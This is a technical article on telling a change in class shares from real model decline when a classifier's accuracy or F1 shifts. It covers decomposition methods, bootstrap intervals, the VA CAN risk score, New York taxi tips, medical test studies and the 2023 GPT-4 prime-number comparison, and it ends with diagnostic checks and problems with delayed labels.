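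Demographers have faced the same problem since the 1950s, when they began to split differences between populations, such as in death rates, into a part due to age structure and a part due to the rates at each age. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* includes the interaction in the main effects, on the grounds that this makes the results easier to interpret. It also notes that race may be a strong predictor of poverty in a regression even though a change in racial composition explains little of the change in the poverty rate between two years. Similarly, a classifier can be far less accurate on one class than on the other, but if the class shares have hardly changed, they explain little of a fall in accuracy.

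Which order to use depends on the question. A team deciding whether to repair the model wants to know how much the metric would improve if the old recall were restored at today's class mix. Changing the mix first gives that figure, which is 2 points. The midpoint is reasonable for a regular report that isn't meant to inform such a decision. The method should stay the same across reports, because switching methods can change the parts by itself.

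It is also better to give the parts in points than as percentages of the total. In the earlier example of a model whose accuracy rose from 0.88 to 0.9225 as its recall fell from 0.60 to 0.40, the mix part is +0.0525 and the model part is −0.01. As a percentage of the total, the class mix would account for 124 percent of the improvement, which is correct but unhelpful.

### An interval for each part

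All the inputs to the split are estimates from a limited number of cases. The simplest way to put an interval on each part is a bootstrap. The analyst draws a new sample from each window, with replacement and of the same size as the window, and repeats the three steps on the new samples. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results for each part form its interval.

Suppose each window of the complaint example holds 1,000 messages. Under the usual normal approximation, the confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to −0.04 for the mix part and from about −0.06 to +0.02 for the model part. A bootstrap should give similar intervals at these counts. The model part's interval includes zero, so a team could not rule out that the model contributed nothing.

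Recall appears to have fallen even though the interval for the model part includes zero. The interval for the change in recall is about −0.09 to −0.01. The model part is less certain because it also includes the noise in specificity, which rests on only 300 messages in the reference window. Each window would need more than about 4,300 messages before the interval for the model part excluded zero. It is therefore worth checking recall and specificity individually before concluding from the split that the model is fine.

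If the same customer can write several messages, the bootstrap should resample customers instead of messages, because messages from one person are not independent. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* similarly resampled people instead of records. Its data had 27.8 million yearly records from 7.2 million veterans, and each of its 2,000 resamples drew one million people with all their records.

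### Splitting F1 and the first-order approximation

The same three steps work for F1. In the complaint example, F1 falls from 0.887 to 0.739. With the new p and the old rates it would have been 0.766, so the mix part is −0.121 and the model part is −0.027. Changing the rates first gives almost the same split, −0.120 and −0.028. On the same messages, the class mix accounts for 82 percent of the fall in F1 but 75 percent of the fall in accuracy, so a split calculated for one metric does not apply to another.

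Prati and de Faria propose a version that uses slopes:

change in metric ≈ (slope in recall × change in recall) + (slope in specificity × change in specificity) + (slope in p × change in p)

The slopes are the metric's derivatives with respect to recall, specificity and p, taken at the midpoint between the two windows. The last term is the mix part, and the other two are the model part. For accuracy, the slopes are p, 1 − p, and recall minus specificity, and the formula matches the midpoint split exactly.

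For F1, the split is only an approximation, and a poor one after a large change in p. F1 falls faster as positives become rarer, so a single slope taken at the midpoint misses much of the drop. They found the following errors for a simulated classifier with recall and specificity of 0.85 and a starting p of 0.50.

| p falls from 0.50 to | Share of the fall in F1 that the formula misses |
|---|---|
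| 0.40 | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 4% |
| 0.20 | 12% |
| 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.05 | 38% |

In the last case, F1 falls by 0.49, but the formula gives 0.30. Applying the formula to many small steps and adding up the results reduces the error. Summing over blocks of 50 cases gave an error of 3 to 5 percent for final values of p of 0.20 or lower. A single slope is accurate enough if only the rates change. With p at 0.50, the error stayed below 1 percent for drops of up to 0.4 in specificity and up to 0.3 in recall.

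With two fully labelled windows, the approximation is unnecessary because recalculating F1 with the old rates is exact and no harder. The stepwise version is useful when there are labels for the whole period between the windows, because the data then determine the order in which to count the changes. If the share of complaints fell in March and recall fell in May, adding up the small steps attributes −0.06 of the change in accuracy to the share and −0.02 to recall. If both fell evenly over the same period, it gives the midpoint figures.

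Prati and de Faria also tested the stepwise split on real data with known causes. They trained a classifier once, froze it, and built streams by drawing cases from each class at chosen rates, so that only p changed. For a fivefold drop in p, the estimated mix part was −0.149 on electricity market data, against a true value of −0.156, and −0.202 on airline data, against −0.216. The model part, which should have been zero, was never larger than 0.006. To imitate a worse model, they shuffled the values of the most important input features, and the estimated model part was within 0.003 of the true value on three data sets. When they made both changes at once, the parts added up to the observed change, but the split differed by the interaction term from the one they got by changing the mix and the rates in a set order.

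### Sorting F1 alarms by cause

Teams that already have an alarm on F1 can use the split to sort its alarms by cause without replacing the monitor. Prati and de Faria simulated a monitor that raises an alarm when F1 leaves a band of three standard errors around its value in a reference window. The stepwise split then divides the change in F1 between the class mix and the model. If the model part makes up at least half of the change, the alarm is classed as a model problem, and otherwise as a change in the class mix. They also tried cut-offs of a quarter and three quarters, but a half gave the best balance between the two kinds of mistake.

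The results depended on how quickly the monitor forgot old cases.

| Memory of the monitor | Alarms from a changed mix, sorted correctly | Alarms from a changed model, sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| about 20 cases | 74% | 96% |
| about 50 cases | 93% | 86% |
| about 100 cases | 98% | 89% |

At the middle setting, a team would avoid 93 percent of the needless investigations caused by changes in p, but would wrongly dismiss 14 percent of the alarms about a real decline. Short memories do badly on alarms caused by changes in p because they make recall and specificity noisy, and the split assigns that noise to the model part. For the same reason, the split treats an alarm caused by noise alone as a model problem.

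Sorting alarms doesn't help when the monitor misses a decline in the model. After p had fallen to 0.05, the F1 monitor reacted to a later decline in only 3 to 19 percent of runs. The model part can also hide a problem if recall falls and specificity rises by amounts that cancel out in F1. The test conditions were favorable, with simulated data, two classes, a fixed classifier, independent errors, a label for every case and a sudden change in p. Real streams will probably give lower figures. Sorting makes sense for a team that has to use an F1 alarm, but that team still needs to monitor recall and specificity directly.

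### A worked case: the CAN risk score

The Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score estimates how likely a veteran is to be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. The US Veterans Health Administration computes it for more than five million patients and converts the probabilities into percentile ranks. Several of its offices treat everyone in the top tenth as high risk. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 with unchanged coefficients and compared them with patients' outcomes by the following March.

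Between 2016 and 2020, F1 at the top-tenth cut-off fell from 26.6 to 22.0 percent, and precision fell from 18.3 to 14.3 percent. Accuracy did not change notably. Over the same years, the share of veterans with the outcome fell from 3.76 to 2.97 percent.

The researchers published the confusion matrix for each year but did not split the change between the class prior and the model. The calculation that follows is not theirs. It takes the recall from 2016, keeps flagging a tenth of veterans, and changes only the class prior to its 2020 value. With a fixed share of people flagged, the formulas become

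precision = p × recall / share flagged

F1 = 2 × p × recall / (share flagged + p)

| Percent | 2016 | 2016 recall at the 2020 prior | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class prior | 3.76 | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| Recall | 48.4 | 48.4 | 48.0 |
| Precision | 18.2 | 14.4 | 14.2 |
| F1 | 26.5 | 22.2 | 21.9 |
| False positive rate | 8.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Accuracy | 89.9 | 89.9 | 89.9 |

The figures come from rounded counts, so they differ from the published metrics by about a tenth of a point. The lower share of positive cases accounts for about 4.3 of the 4.5 points that F1 lost and 3.8 of the 4.0 points that precision lost. Recall fell by less than half a point in four years.

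The false positive rate needs explaining, since a change in p should not affect it when the classes themselves stay the same. That holds for a fixed score threshold, but the CAN cut-off is a fixed share of people. In 2016, of every 1,000 veterans, 100 were on the high-risk list, and about 18 of those went on to have the outcome. At the 2020 prior and the old recall only about 14 would have had it. The list still has 100 places, so people without the outcome fill the other four. In symbols,

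false positive rate = (share flagged − p × recall) / (1 − p)

which rises as p falls, as long as recall is higher than the share flagged. This accounts for about 0.32 of the 0.34 points by which the false positive rate rose. The study converts that rise into 18,288 additional false positives, and nearly all of them follow from keeping the list the same length while fewer veterans had the outcome.

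The three-step split gives the wrong answer here if it ignores the cut-off. Holding both the recall and the false positive rate at their 2016 values gives an F1 of 22.7 at the new prior, which would leave 0.8 points for the model part instead of 0.3. Where an organisation flags a fixed number or share of cases, the recalculation has to hold the share fixed too. Even then it is slightly off, because with fewer positives the top tenth reaches further down the scores, so recall should have risen a little. The true model part is therefore probably somewhat larger than 0.3.

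The steady accuracy is a coincidence. With a fixed share flagged,

accuracy = 1 − share flagged − p × (1 − 2 × recall)

and with a recall of 0.48 the last bracket is only 0.04, so p hardly matters. Had recall been 0.80 at the same cut-off, the same fall in p would have lowered accuracy by about half a point.

The choice of reference year affects the split. Recall fell from 50.2 percent in 2019 to 48.0 percent in 2020, which the researchers translate into 3,534 fewer veterans correctly identified as high risk. Measured from 2019, about half of the two-point fall in F1 comes from the model. But recall calculated from the published counts was 48.4, 48.2 and 47.4 percent in the three years before 2019, so 2019 looks like an unusually good year and 2020 like a return to normal. The researchers' interval for the one-year change, −4.9 to +0.3 points, includes zero, though they describe their intervals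 as conservative.

The researchers suggest two possible mechanisms for the decline, a drop in the outcome rate and a shift in the inputs. The inputs that shifted were chiefly measures of how people used health care during the pandemic, such as hospital admissions, office visits and telehealth. When the researchers retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted most, the drift did not shrink. This fits the calculation above, since changing the inputs cannot raise the number of positives. A perfect model with the same list length could have reached a precision of 37.6 percent in 2016 but only 29.7 percent in 2020.

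They recommend regular audits, with recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones. This is sensible advice for risk models in general, but retraining would probably have done little about this fall in F1 and precision.

The calculation does not test whether the predicted probabilities are still accurate, because the top-tenth cut-off uses only the order of the scores. The researchers found that the model had become miscalibrated in the highest risk groups even though the area under the ROC curve was stable. In their summary table, the average predicted risk was 3.7 percent in both 2016 and 2020, while the actual rate fell from 3.8 to 3.0 percent, so by 2020 the predictions were on average about a quarter too high. The four counts are also not enough to test whether the cases within each class are still the same. Recall could stay near 48 percent because several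 changes offset one another, and the people admitted to hospital during a pandemic may not resemble those admitted in 2016.

A change in a metric can do harm even when the class mix explains it. The agency tracks what share of high-risk veterans receive a palliative care visit. Between 2018 and 2020, the share of flagged veterans who did not have the outcome rose from 81.6 to 85.7 percent, so the measure increasingly described people who were not at high risk.

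### Tools that split by inputs

Several general tools are meant to explain a fall in performance, but most divide the change into a part due to the inputs, P(x), and a part due to the relation between inputs and labels, P(y | x), rather than between the class shares and the model. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) links this approach to the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Economists use that method, for instance, to split an income gap between two groups into a part due to their different characteristics and a part due to different outcomes for people with the same characteristics.

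Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70 percent there and 61 percent in Maryland. Comparing the kinds of people found in both states, they attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a difference in the relation between inputs and labels, with a standard error of about one point. The model had no information on education, which affects employment and differs between the states. After they added it, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70 percent.

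The same kind of tool misleads when the real cause is a change in class shares. Label shift generally changes the relation from inputs to labels, and it can also change the overall distribution of inputs, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes. The tool can therefore split this one cause between the part for inputs and the part for the relation.

In the original complaint example, accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.78 while both rates stayed the same. Suppose there are only two kinds of messages, those with complaint-like wording, which the classifier flags, and those without it.

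| | Reference window (p = 0.70) | Current window (p = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages with complaint-like wording | 72% | 54% |
| Complaints among those messages | 87.5% | 66.7% |
| Complaints among the rest | 25% | 8.7% |

Every row has changed, though the only cause is that complaints became rarer. The fall of 0.06 now divides as follows.

| Method | Input part | Label-given-input part |
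|---|---|---|
| Change the inputs first | −0.023 | −0.038 |
| Change the relation first | +0.044 | −0.104 |
| Average of the two orders | +0.011 | −0.071 |

A team reading the bottom row would conclude that customers' wording had changed in meaning, that this had lowered accuracy by seven points, and that it needed new training data. The split by class shares attributes −0.06 to the mix and nothing to the model. Even the sign of the input part depends on the order in which the parts are calculated.

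*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes two situations in which a model's error rises by exactly the same amount. In one, the label causes the input and the distribution of labels shifts. In the other, the input causes the label and the distribution of inputs shifts. The right explanation differs, but you can't tell from the figures alone which applies. In general, no amount of passively collected data can establish the direction of causation, so someone has to specify it.

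Their own method takes that causal knowledge as given and averages over every order in which the changes could have occurred. The result is called a Shapley value, after a game theory method for dividing a joint gain fairly among players. With two parts, it is the average of the two orders, so for accuracy it gives the midpoint split. When they simulated label shift and supplied the correct causal structure, the method assigned the whole change in accuracy to the labels. The opposite mistake is also possible. When they changed only the relation from inputs to labels and split the resulting change by class shares, both parts were nonzero.

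In another experiment, on coloured images of handwritten digits, they varied the share of each class, and the method attributed hardly any change in accuracy to these shifts. They put this down to similar error rates in the two classes, in which case the accuracy formula also predicts little change.

The method of Cai and colleagues can also split a change by class shares if the label replaces the inputs. In the example where recall falls to 0.85, the method compares the two windows at an intermediate mix of 56 percent complaints. The resulting split is −0.052 for the class mix and −0.028 for the model, close to the midpoint. They recommend an ordinary bootstrap for the intervals. Neither their method nor that of Zhang and colleagues applies directly to F1, because both require a metric that is an average over individual cases. Recalculating F1 with the old rates does not require this.

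The split by class shares is not always the right one. In weather forecasting, today's conditions lead to tomorrow's rain, so a rainier month is a change in the inputs, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* calls the idea of label shift incoherent there. With medical images, the direction of cause can be ambiguous. A disease produces what appears in the image, which suggests label shift, but Zhang and colleagues assumed the reverse for a set of tumour slides because pathologists had assigned the labels by looking at them. On that assumption, a hospital that simply had more slides with tumours would appear to have had a shift in its inputs.

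Running both splits is useful when the direction of causation is in doubt. If recall and specificity are unchanged in the split by class shares, and the split by inputs divides the change between its two parts, a change in p is the simpler explanation. If only the input part of the split by inputs differs from zero, a change in the inputs is the better explanation.

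## Telling a change in class shares from a change in behaviour

When accuracy and the share of positives fall together, two explanations are usually plausible. Either the class mix changed and the model works as before, or the people whose behaviour it predicts now act differently. A study of New York taxi tips is a good test case because its researchers drew both conclusions from the same data.

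### Taxi tips in March 2020

Shankar and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a taxi rider would tip more than 10 percent of the fare. They used the city's public 2020 taxi records, which cover a few million rides a month with 17 attributes each. They trained and validated the model on January's rides, treated 1 February as the deployment date, and then tracked accuracy over seven-day sliding windows.

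In mid-March, accuracy dropped sharply. The share of rides with a tip above 10 percent fell at the same time, and the two curves had much the same shape. The researchers presume that the pandemic caused the fall in tips.

They first conclude that accuracy may have fallen because fewer riders were tipping. They warn that someone who never looked at the share of tippers might decide that riders had changed how they tip, and retrain on recent data without allowing for the new class balance.

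Later in the same paper, the researchers compare each week's real accuracy with an estimate. They calculate the estimate by averaging the model's training accuracy across pickup areas, weighted by each area's share of current rides. Around the start of the pandemic, the two figures moved far apart. They say this indicates "a change in how riders are tipping drivers" and is a reason to retrain.

The first conclusion is that the class mix is to blame, and the second is that the riders are. The paper, a short position paper on the limits of accuracy as a metric, does not reconcile the two. It also does not give weekly recall or specificity, which would have helped decide between them.

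### The limits of reweighting by input group

The reweighted estimate is the accuracy the model would have if only the mix of areas that rides come from had changed and the model were still as accurate in each area as before. If real accuracy differs from this estimate, the new mix of areas is not the whole explanation. Label shift alone can cause such a gap, so the gap does not show that riders behave differently.

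Suppose the company with the complaint classifier groups its messages by the customer's region. In the reference window, 70 percent of messages in every region are complaints, and accuracy is 0.84 in each. After the company fixes its product, 40 percent of messages in every region are complaints. Any weighted average of the reference accuracies is 0.84, so the estimate stays at 0.84 while real accuracy falls to 0.78. The six-point gap looks like concept drift, but recall and specificity have not changed.

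A more informative grouping helps only partly. In the earlier version of the example with two kinds of message, the classifier was right on 87.5 percent of messages with complaint-like wording and 75 percent of the rest. The share with such wording fell from 72 to 54 percent, which gives an estimate of 0.54 × 0.875 + 0.46 × 0.75 = 0.82. That is still almost four percentage points too high, and no finer grouping is possible because wording is the only input. The method assumes that the probability of each label for a given input stays the same, which is generally not true under label shift.

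Once labels arrive, a team can weight by class instead, as in the three-step split, which gives the correct 0.78.

Another weakness of the taxi estimate is that it starts from accuracy on the training set. A random forest is often far more accurate on its training rides than on new ones, so there may be a gap between estimated and measured accuracy from the first week. Only growth in that gap is informative. Accuracy on held-out January rides would be a better starting point.

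Shankar and colleagues also tracked the model's loss, which measures how wrong each prediction is. The 70th percentile of the loss jumped the most, just as accuracy fell. This doesn't separate the two explanations either. If wrong predictions have larger losses than right ones, the 70th percentile is the loss of a right prediction while accuracy is above 0.70 and the loss of a wrong one once accuracy drops below 0.70, whatever caused the drop.

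### Fewer tippers or different tippers

"Riders changed how they tip" can mean that fewer people tip or that different people tip. The share of tippers can fall because tippers take fewer taxis or because the same riders stop tipping. Only the first of these causes can be label shift.

The following figures are invented, and match those of the complaint classifier. Out of 1,000 rides, a model flags 720 as likely to bring a tip, and 630 of them do. Of the other 280, 70 bring a tip. The share of tipped rides then falls from 70 to 40 percent in one of three ways:

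- **Tippers ride less.** Many tippers stay at home. The remaining tippers and non-tippers take the same sorts of ride as before.
- **Tippers stop tipping.** The same rides take place, but three in seven tippers, at random, no longer tip.
- **Tipping moves.** The same rides take place, but now 300 of the 720 flagged rides and 100 of the other 280 bring a tip.

| | Before | Tippers ride less | Tippers stop tipping | Tipping moves |
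|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rides with a tip | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Estimate reweighted by flagged and unflagged rides | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Weekly recall and specificity can distinguish the three cases, which all have the same share of tipped rides and a gap between the reweighted estimate and real accuracy. If tippers ride less, both rates stay the same. If a random subset of tippers stops tipping, recall stays the same because the remaining tippers are representative of the original group. Specificity falls because the former tippers' rides still look like tipped rides but now count as negatives. If tipping moves to other rides, both rates fall.

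Recall and specificity for each week from February to April would therefore do much to show whether the change in the taxi case came from class shares or from behaviour. The ride records are public, so anyone can compute both measures.

Tippers plausibly rode less. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *As City Continues Phased Reopening, New TLC Data Highlights COVID’s Impact* (2020) reports an 84 percent fall in demand for taxis and for-hire vehicles. But after a fall that large, the tippers who still took taxis were probably not a random sample of January's tippers, so recall is unlikely to have stayed exactly the same.

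### Cash tips in the records

Another possible explanation is how the city records tips. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Data Dictionary* (2025) states that the tip field includes credit card tips but not cash tips. An older copy has the same rule, so it probably applied in 2020 too. A rider who pays the fare and a 20 percent tip in cash therefore appears in the data as having tipped nothing.

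Cash tips aren't recorded, so if riders switch from cards to cash, the recorded share of tippers falls even if everyone tips as before. A model without payment type as an input would then show steady recall and falling specificity, much as in the table when tippers stop tipping. A model with that input would learn that cash rides never have a recorded tip and would classify nearly all of them correctly, so a switch to cash would tend to raise its accuracy.

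*Changing Demand for New York Yellow Cabs during the COVID-19 Pandemic* compared the weeks from March to early June 2020 with the same weeks of 2019 and found that the share of cash payments fell in the central commercial districts and rose in residential parts of East Harlem. Accuracy within a pickup area could therefore have changed because people there paid differently, which is another reason to distrust an estimate that assumes this accuracy stayed the same.

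Because the records include the payment type, an analyst can compute recall and specificity for card rides only and track the share of cash rides separately.

### The dispute over whether per-class rates hold

In 2005 the journal *Machine Learning* published an exchange about how safe it is to assume that recall and specificity stay the same when class shares change.

The ROC curve stays the same under label shift. In *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, Webb and Ting (2005) argue that people should not rely on this when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies change at different rates, or when the inputs cause the class.

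In their example of inputs that cause the class, a golfer plays only when free and when the weather is pleasant. Suppose a classifier is given the weather but not the golfer's diary, and predicts golf on every pleasant day. If half of all days are pleasant and the golfer is free on half of all days, independently of the weather, the golfer plays on 25 percent of days, and the classifier has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0.67.

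Now suppose the golfer plays on 45 percent of days. Specificity rises to 0.91 if the cause is a lighter schedule, with 90 percent of days free, but falls to 0.18 if the cause is better weather, with 90 percent of days pleasant. The class prior is the same in both cases, so an analyst cannot predict from the prior alone how the rates will change.

Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accept the point for problems of this kind but say that in many real problems the class causes the inputs. One of their examples is an epidemic in which, as in the pneumonia outbreak, infected people have the same symptoms as before unless the organism mutates. Another is a factory that coats fluorescent tubes with heated vapour. As the heating elements age, they fail more often and more tubes have poor coatings, but a poor coating gives the same test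 readings as before. In both examples, the share of positives changes because one source produces more cases of the same kind.

Fawcett and Flach also concede that the rates can change even when the class causes the inputs. In mobile phone fraud, the legitimate users include business people, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies, and each group calls differently. If the number of teenagers grows faster than the rest, the behaviour of the whole legitimate class changes, and the false positive rate may change with it. Webb and Ting make the same point about subclasses, so the two sides agree on the theory but differ on how often the problem occurs. Fawcett and Flach say it is impossible to state which causal direction is more common in machine learning.

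Taxi tips may not fit label shift, because the length, place and time of a ride come before the tip and plausibly influence it, whereas in an epidemic the disease causes the symptoms. Label shift could still arise if some lasting trait, such as being a tourist, affects both where people ride and whether they tip.

### Evidence from medical tests

The assumption suits medicine because diseases cause symptoms. Clinicians commonly treat sensitivity (recall) and specificity as fixed properties of a test. Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, checked this on 6,909 studies of diagnostic accuracy from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, they ranked the studies by prevalence and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter.

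In the quarter with the highest prevalence, the odds that a test detected a sick patient were 1.47 times as high (95 percent interval 1.37 to 1.58), and the odds that it cleared a healthy one were 0.47 times as high (0.44 to 0.51). With these ratios, a test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 at low prevalence would have a sensitivity of about 0.85 and a specificity of about 0.81 at high prevalence.

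Murad and colleagues were following up a smaller analysis of 23 meta-analyses, in which some rates differed by as much as 40 percentage points between the lowest and the highest prevalence. When rates change that much, the constant-rate formula can fail badly, as it does for the studies of CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At a prevalence of 25 percent, the analysis put sensitivity at 0.69 and specificity at 0.97, which makes accuracy 0.90. At a prevalence of 82 percent, it put sensitivity at 0.98 and specificity at 0.58, which makes accuracy 0.91. With the first pair of rates, the formula would have predicted a fall to 0.74.

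That example is extreme. In 15 of the 23 meta-analyses, the association with prevalence was not statistically significant for either rate. The meta-analyses also compare studies from different places, with different patients, thresholds and reference standards, so they may overstate how much the rates change over time at one hospital. They show that populations with a different prevalence often have different kinds of patients too. This is enough to undermine the assumption, even though it does not show that prevalence itself alters a test.

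### Easy cases, hard cases and wrong labels

The leading explanation is the spectrum effect, a change in the mix of easy and hard cases within each class. Doctors define many diseases as values above a cutoff on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar. People close to the cutoff, on either side, are hard to classify. When the whole population moves up the scale, a larger share of the sick are far above the cutoff and easy to detect, while a larger share of the healthy are just below it and easily mistaken for sick. As a result, sensitivity rises with prevalence and specificity falls.

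*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* simulated the spectrum effect by shifting the average of the scale while keeping the cutoff fixed. Sensitivity and specificity varied by 30 percent. The effect also explains why a test that hospital specialists developed on patients with suspected disease usually has lower sensitivity and higher specificity in general practice, where the disease is rarer.

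The complaint classifier can have the same problem. Suppose its recall is 0.95 on angry complaints and 0.70 on mild ones. In the reference window, 700 of every 1,000 messages are complaints, 560 angry and 140 mild, so overall recall is 0.90. The faulty product caused most of the anger, so after the repair the same customers send 60 angry complaints, the same 140 mild ones and the same 300 other messages. The share of complaints is 40 percent, as in the earlier example, but recall is now (57 + 98) / 200 = 0.775. Accuracy is therefore 0.73, instead of the 0.78 it would be if recall had stayed at 0.90.

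Mild complaints read as they always did, and the model catches the same share of each kind of complaint, but a split by class shares would attribute those five extra points to the model. The change even counts as concept drift under the narrow definition. Only a breakdown of recall by kind of complaint would show that recall within each kind has stayed the same.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) formalise this pattern as sparse joint shift in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*. The labels and a few features change together, while the distribution of the other features, given the label and those few, stays the same. In their example, a model predicts which customers will leave a company. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but within each state those who leave look as they did before. Recall over the whole country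 can then change even though recall in each state does not.

Labelling errors can also make steady rates appear to change. Suppose labellers mislabel 5 percent of messages, independently of the classifier. When positives are rare, many of the messages labelled positive are really negatives, and the classifier correctly leaves most of those unflagged. For the complaint classifier, with a true recall of 0.90, measured recall would be 0.89 when 70 percent of messages are complaints, 0.86 at 40 percent and only 0.60 at 5 percent. A team with few positives should therefore check a sample of its missed positives by hand before concluding that the model is at fault.

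### Three or more classes

In the three-class example from Prati and de Faria, the specificity of class A against the rest fell under pure label shift. They prove that it equals

specificity for A = 1 − sum over the other classes k of (share of k among cases that are not A) × (rate at which the model mistakes k for A)

In the example, C grows from half to three quarters of the cases that are not A, and the model labels a quarter of C cases as A. Specificity therefore falls from 1 − 1/2 × 1/4 = 7/8 to 1 − 3/4 × 1/4 = 13/16, and precision for A falls from 6/7 to 4/5.

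Specificity for A is safe to use if the other classes keep their proportions to one another, or if the model mistakes each of them for A at the same rate. The formula shows that in either case a change in class shares does not affect it. Otherwise, the team needs the rows of the confusion matrix. For ten classes that means 90 independent rates, and the rows for rare classes will be noisy.

A binary classifier has the same weakness if its negative class contains different kinds of cases. The "other messages" in the complaint example might be questions, thanks and spam. If the classifier often mistakes questions for complaints but never makes that mistake with spam, an increase in spam will raise its specificity.

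### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the taxi study, the class mix changed and the model stayed the same. A well-known 2023 test instead put the same questions to two versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that researchers asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6 percent of the time and the June version 2.4 percent.

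All 500 numbers were prime, so with "prime" as the positive class, the test measured recall and could not measure specificity. A program would score 100 percent by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite".

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". It concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence the model had lost an ability.

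A revised version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) added 500 composite numbers to the original test. The two rates at the top of the table come from its confusion matrices. The last row applies the accuracy formula to all whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, about 11 percent of which are prime.

| Percent | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes called prime | 97.6 | 2.4 |
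| Composites called composite | 70.4 | 99.8 |
| Accuracy if all the numbers are prime | 97.6 | 2.4 |
| Accuracy if half are prime | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Accuracy if 11 percent are prime | 73 | 89 |

The June version's accuracy can be very low, mediocre or higher than its predecessor's, depending on the share of primes in the test, because it had begun to answer "composite" to almost everything. It had also stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked for it, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

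It is less clear whether GPT-4 also lost any skill. In the revised test, the March version could tell primes from composites, with accuracy averaging 84 percent over the two classes, while the June version performed close to chance. But on the composites in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the March version showed hardly any skill.

The two sets of composites differed in difficulty. The revised test drew its composites at random, and about 95 percent of composites in that range are divisible by a number below 30. The critics had removed all such numbers from their set to prevent shortcuts. The March version's 70 percent score on composites may therefore come mostly from easy ones, which would be a spectrum effect.

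### Checks in order

These checks are for a team that has seen accuracy change and has labels for both time windows. The early checks take little work and can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Check how the labels came about.** Look for a change in who records the label, which cases get one and what counts as positive. If one channel never records positives, as with cash tips, leave it out and track its share separately.
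2. **Compute the class prior, recall and specificity for each week, with counts.** With three or more classes, compute the rows of the confusion matrix. A recall of 0.90 on 400 positives has a standard error of 1.5 points, so a one-point dip means nothing.
3. **Reweight by class.** If the old rates at the new class shares give the real accuracy, and both rates have held, the class mix explains the change.
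4. **Compare the scores within each class.** Plot the model's scores for the positives in both windows, and do the same for the negatives. If the scores of the positives have moved towards the threshold, the cases have changed even if recall has hardly moved yet.
5. **Run the current model on a fixed set of old cases.** The set should contain both classes and a range of easy and hard cases. If the answers differ from the stored ones, the software, the threshold or the model's answering habits have changed.
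6. **Break any rate that moved down by kind of case.** Useful groups are payment type, region, severity or source. If the rates within each group have held, the mix of easy and hard cases has changed.
7. **Read a sample of the new errors.** If a rate has fallen within a group and the model still gives its old answers on the fixed set, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed. The sample should show how, and the team needs to know that before it decides whether to retrain.

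## Measuring the class shares when labels arrive late or only for some cases

The checks so far need a true label for every case in both windows, and many deployed classifiers never get all of them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* gives three examples. Fraud may be discovered only through an investigation or a later chargeback, a subscription service has to wait through a period of inactivity before it knows that a customer has left, and a lender learns of a default months after granting the loan. The cases without labels are rarely a random selection, so the available labels can show a change in the class prior that never happened.

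### Positives that nobody has confirmed yet

A classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 scores a window of 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. It flags 80 positives and 45 negatives, so its precision is 80 / 125 = 0.64. Two weeks later, investigators have confirmed only 30 of the 100 positives. They confirmed flagged and unflagged positives at the same rate, so 24 of the 30 are flagged cases.

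The dashboard's figures depend on how it treats the other 70 positives. Fraud systems commonly treat a payment as legitimate until someone reports it, which counts all 70 as negatives. Where negatives also get labels, a team can instead leave out unlabeled cases. The last column assumes that all 900 negatives already have labels.

| | All labels known | Unconfirmed cases count as negative | Only labelled cases count |
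|---|---|---|---|
| Class prior | 10% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy | 0.935 | 0.893 | 0.945 |

In the middle column, p seems to have fallen to 3 percent and precision to 19 percent. Measured specificity has fallen too, because 56 of the unconfirmed positives are flagged and now look like false alarms. Recall is steady while specificity falls, as in the taxi example where some tippers stopped tipping, so a team could easily mistake late confirmations for a change in behaviour.

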